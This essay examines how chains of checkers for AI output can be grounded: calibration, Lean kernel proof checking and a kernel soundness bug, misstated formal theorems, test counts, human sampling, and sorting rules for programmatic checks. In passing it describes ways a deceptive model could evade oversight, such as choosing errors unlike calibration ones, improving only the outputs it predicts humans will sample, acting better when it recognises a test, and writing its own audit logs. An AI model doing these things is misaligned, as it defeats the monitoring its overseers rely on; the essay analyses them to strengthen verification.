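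People can have good evidence for ending a chain of checkers at a particular point without asking another model. For instance, they can read a short program or look up how often an instrument has been right. The sceptics' complaint that any stopping point is arbitrary therefore has less force against checkers.

A chain of checkers can end with a reliable checker and still fail if that checker examines the wrong thing. Yin built a system in which a model broke mathematics problems into parts and an ordinary program checked them. The program gave the right verdict in all 42 of its own tests, but the whole system solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while a model working alone solved all 20 each time. The model in the system sometimes gave the program the wrong subproblems, or changed the final answer where the program couldn't check it.

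### Judging an instrument by its results

The sociologist Harry Collins found a similar circle in laboratory science and called it the experimenter's regress. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium cylinders. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. To judge whether their detectors were good enough, they had to know whether there were waves to detect, but they could find that out only with a good detector. Collins argued that experiments alone couldn't break the circle, and that physicists settled the dispute partly by judging one another's competence.

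Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, replied that physicists can calibrate their instruments. Weber's critics had sent pulses of known energy into their detectors and confirmed that the detectors registered them. Collins answered that this test assumes a real wave affects a detector in the same way as the pulses do.

Developers can calibrate a checker, as physicists calibrate an instrument, by testing it on questions with known answers or on planted errors. There is no regress for work of that kind. The regress returns when developers use the checker on work that nobody can judge, because they then have to assume that the real errors resemble the planted ones. This assumption is riskier for AI than for physics, since a deceptive model can choose errors unlike any the checker has been tested on.

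Kadaboina describes much the same problem as a "measurement regress". To measure how accurate a reviewing model is, developers need to know the correct verdicts. For code, these usually come from tests, but tests miss bugs, and writing better tests is the work that the reviewer was supposed to save. If developers use a stronger model as the standard instead, they need to know how accurate that model is.

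A small experiment by Kadaboina shows how this can distort a measurement. Three Claude models reviewed the reference solutions, which are supposed to be correct, to programming problems from two benchmarks. By majority vote, they flagged 5 percent of 40 HumanEval solutions and 42 percent of 60 MBPP solutions as buggy. Kadaboina examined the flagged solutions and found that some from MBPP had real defects that the tests had missed, so the 42 percent partly reflects gaps in the tests rather than false alarms. Only one person judged these cases, and the way Kadaboina chose the prompts may also explain some of the difference between the benchmarks.

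### Adding more checkers

Suppose that 5 percent of errors escape every available checker, and that each checker independently misses 20 percent of the rest. The share of errors that gets past n checkers is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^n

One checker misses 24 percent of the errors, two together miss 8.8 percent, and three miss 5.8 percent. A fourth would lower the rate to 5.2 percent, and no number of checkers would bring it below 5 percent. If the checkers each missed 24 percent but failed independently, three would miss only 1.4 percent.

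Comparing the checkers with one another doesn't reveal the missing 5 percent. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next, and the same method can estimate how many errors remain undiscovered. Out of 1,000 errors, two of these checkers would find 760 each, with 608 on both lists. The method then gives a total of 760 × 760 / 608, or 950. That total correctly includes the 38 errors that both checkers missed by chance, but it leaves out the 50 that neither can detect. Finding those 50 requires a source of evidence that doesn't share the checkers' blind spot.

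Extra checkers can also raise more false alarms. In Kadaboina's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 alone caught 98 of 100 planted bugs and flagged 51 of the 100 original solutions. Haiku and models from two other companies caught every planted bug when a flag from any of the three counted, but they also flagged 79 of the originals. When only unanimous flags counted, they flagged 25 of the originals but missed 17 planted bugs.

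### A program that checks proofs

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, on 20 November 2026. The next day, the communities of Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

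Nobody had to read the 17 million lines. Lean has a small core program, called the kernel, that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so people don't have to trust Claude or the software that prepared the proof for the kernel. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Two independently written checkers accepted the whole proof, one in 28 minutes and the other in just over three. They worked from an exported copy that contained only the proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

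Premise 5 is false here because the chain ends at an ordinary program instead of a model. One can still ask who checked the program, a question that became pressing in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. An independent checker, nanoda, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Its developers had already fixed that bug, but the copy used was a week old. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had carried over that part of the kernel's design.

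In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) concluded that independent checkers are of doubtful value. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that a kernel had passed, and he compared keeping one to towing a spare car that also breaks down. De Moura concluded the opposite because the false proof needed a separate bug in each program. De Moura's argument seems stronger, if the second checker is up to date and isn't a copy of the first. Paulson's lack of examples is weak evidence because people had found very few serious bugs of this kind in Lean before 2026, as Breitner (2026) points out in *Riemann con leche*.

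Breitner's own answer was to have Claude write a new checker, con-leche, along with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. Con-leche was one of the two programs that accepted the whole Riemann proof in Sutherland's record. Nobody has to trust Claude that the proof about con-leche is correct, because the official kernel checked it, as De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. A programming mistake in con-leche could let a false theorem through only if the official kernel had accepted a wrong proof about con-leche. A fault in the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program could still cause an error, so Breitner made a second version in another programming language, where the same fault is unlikely to occur.

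The proof about con-leche also assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is free of contradictions. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a 1997 result that translates a logic like Lean's into set theory with extra axioms about very large sets. No proof can remove the assumption that set theory is consistent without making another at least as strong. This chain of checks therefore ends with mathematicians' experience of using set theory for about a century without finding a contradiction in its standard axioms.

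### Does the theorem say what people meant?

A kernel can check that a proof proves the theorem as written in Lean, but not that this is the theorem people had in mind. The Riemann hypothesis is about where the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero. In Mathlib's version, if the function is zero at s, then the real part of s is 1/2, unless s is 1 or equals −2(n + 1) for some natural number n. The second exception covers −2, −4, −6 and so on, where the function is known to be zero.

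Suppose this definition mistakenly let n be any complex number. Every s would then be an exception, because n = −s/2 − 1 always satisfies the equation. The "Riemann hypothesis" would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of a few lines.

People had guarded against this kind of mistake before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported the formal statement more than a year earlier, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully. After the release, two tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one stated in Mathlib. Alpöge also proved a more general version about related functions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* notes that those statements came from his release, not from Mathlib, so readers couldn't rely on the earlier vetting.

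Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of a misstated theorem that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would soon notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous. In October 2026 OpenAI published 290 theorems with accompanying Lean code, and in around 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which dates from 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who heard that the paper had been "checked in Lean" could easily be misled.

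The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state formally because Mathlib already contains the definitions it needs. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs over 10,000 additional lines. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and *…and the proof is checked in Lean* does not mention anyone who claims to have carefully checked the most complicated definitions. According to the post, by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

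This is the experimenter's regress again, since the result is being used to show that the instrument works. The result does provide some evidence, because if the definitions had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom couldn't have proved it. But if they had included extra groups, the theorem would still be true, though weaker than mathematicians think.

People can misread a formal statement, just as they can misread a proof. But mathematicians decide what they mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so there is no higher authority on that question.

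### Tests and real-world outcomes

Most work doesn't come with a formal proof. Developers can instead run a program on test cases, and the results don't depend on any model's opinion. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought to try. Yin notes that most HumanEval problems have three to five tests. The model in Yin's study passed the tests for all 164 problems, but so few tests can't show how often its programs fail in unusual cases.

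Ruling out rare failures by testing takes many tests. If a program passes N randomly chosen tests without a failure, its users can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about 3/N of the time. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses therefore takes about 3,000 tests, and less than once in a million takes about 3 million. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, which isn't so if a model behaves better when it recognises a test.

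Real-world outcomes can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Whether a forecast comes true or a bridge stands doesn't depend on what any model said beforehand. But an outcome can show that a plan failed without showing which step was at fault, and it rarely shows what would have happened under a different plan. Outcomes also often come too late. If a mistake could do irreversible harm, developers can't wait for the outcome to find out whether the checker was right.

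Someone or something also has to record the outcome. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives the example of an AI agent that handles credit and must not log a customer's consent unless the customer has explicitly given it. A program can easily check whether the log contains a "yes", but because the agent writes the log, the program would only confirm the agent's own account.

Yin also warns against using a record of one thing as evidence of another. A confirmation can show that a customer approved a payment, but not that the payment arrived. Yin cites a security system that blocked every unauthorised action in its tests when its records were intact. When 10 percent of the confirmation records were forged, 8.8 percent of attacks succeeded.

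Kadaboina's proposal, *Pramāṇa*, is meant to make such records easier to check. An agent attaches a source to each claim, and for measurements and quotations an ordinary program can compare the claim with the source. If a lending agent reports that an applicant's debts are below 40 percent of income, the program can look up the figure, so that step of the chain doesn't need a model. The check doesn't establish that the lending rule is fair, and an agent that controls the source can invent the figure there too.

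### People checking a sample

If neither a proof nor a test can settle a question, developers can ask people to judge a random sample of the outputs a checker has passed. Suppose a checker has passed 10,000 reports, and people examine 100 of them and find 2 that are wrong. The best estimate of the error rate is 2 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 7 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent, they would need to examine about 300 reports and find no errors. At half an hour each, that takes 150 hours. Using model judges as well can reduce the number of reports people need to examine, but people still need to examine some.

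Sampling is a poor way to find rare disasters. If one report in 10,000 would cause serious harm, a sample of 300 has only a 3 percent chance of including such a report. The sample also has to be random, because a generator that can predict which reports people will read can make those reports better than the rest.

The measurement regress applies to human reviewers too, because they also make mistakes. If reviewers miss a third of the errors, a true error rate of 3 percent will look like 2 percent, however large the sample. False alarms can distort the result even more. If 1 percent of the reports are wrong and reviewers also reject 2 percent of the correct ones, most of the errors they record will be false alarms. To correct for these mistakes, developers need to know how often reviewers make them, which requires more accurate verdicts from another source.

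A simple program can sometimes catch what a person overlooks. In a small study with fictional medical cases, Yin wrote a rule that flagged diagnoses made without enough information. The rule caught all three of the model's overconfident diagnoses, including one that the human reviewer had marked as correct. Yin decided what counted as overconfident, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement.

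Having people check a sample of outputs is still valuable because their mistakes often differ from those of models, so they may catch errors that escape every model in the chain. For the same reason, the outside experts who marked DeepSeekMath-V2's competition proofs provided better evidence than the model's own checks. But human judgement is a weaker place to end the chain when people can't say what they want, or when the generator was trained to satisfy the same people who now review it.

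### Who decides which check applies?

Somebody has to decide which questions a program can settle and which need judgement. A few lines of code can check whether a company has kept its logs for 24 months, but deciding whether a disclosure is "adequate" takes judgement. Rhodes tested whether models can make this decision by having four of them, including GPT-4o and two versions of Claude, sort 832 such requirements. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but often disagreed about requirements from the EU's AI Act and American financial guidance.

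No model was reliably cautious. On the legal texts, GPT-4o wrongly labelled only 1 percent of the requirements that needed judgement as ones a program could settle. On the rules of a working credit agent, it did so for 71 percent. This is the more dangerous mistake, because a program then approves actions that nobody has properly assessed, and no one knows to check them again. Most of the models were old, but a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later made this mistake for 92 percent of such requirements in the credit agent's rules.

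When all four models agreed that a program could settle a requirement from the legal texts, they were right 97 percent of the time, but that figure is less certain than it looks because another model had supplied the "right" answers. On the credit agent's rules, they were right only 83 percent of the time, and 67 percent of those rules were suitable for a program anyway. Agreement was less informative there because the models all tended toward the same answer. Rhodes also had a person sort 53 financial rules without seeing the models' answers, and agreement on those was low as well.

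More detailed instructions made the models agree more often but did not make them reliable. With these instructions, the models became unanimous on 71 legal requirements they had disagreed about, but their answer was right for only 58 percent of them. Always answering that a program could settle the question would have been right for 75 percent.

Rhodes also tried writing a program for each requirement and keeping it if its verdicts matched those of a judge model, though a program can match the judge's mistakes as well as its correct verdicts. This selected 43 programs, 79 percent of them for requirements that a program could settle. But for 16 of the 43, the judge had given the same verdict in every case, so matching it proved little. Among the other 27, the share was 67 percent, hardly better than the 62 percent expected from choosing at random.

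Rhodes's final method keeps a program only if the program reads records that the agent can't alter, its verdict changes when the relevant facts change, and its verdict stays the same when only the wording changes. The method doesn't ask a model for its opinion of the program. On the credit agent's 73 rules, it accepted 20 programs, 3 of them wrongly. A unanimous vote among the models had accepted 41 rules, 7 wrongly. The new method was therefore about as accurate as the vote but replaced about half as many judgements. It also can't detect when a program omits part of its rule. One rule had three parts, and its program checked only one.

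People could sort 73 rules themselves and would need to do it again only if the rules changed. But Rhodes cites a count of more than a million binding restrictions in US federal regulations, and a single company may have to follow thousands of them. At that scale, people can check only a sample of the sorting, with the same costs and errors as any other sample.
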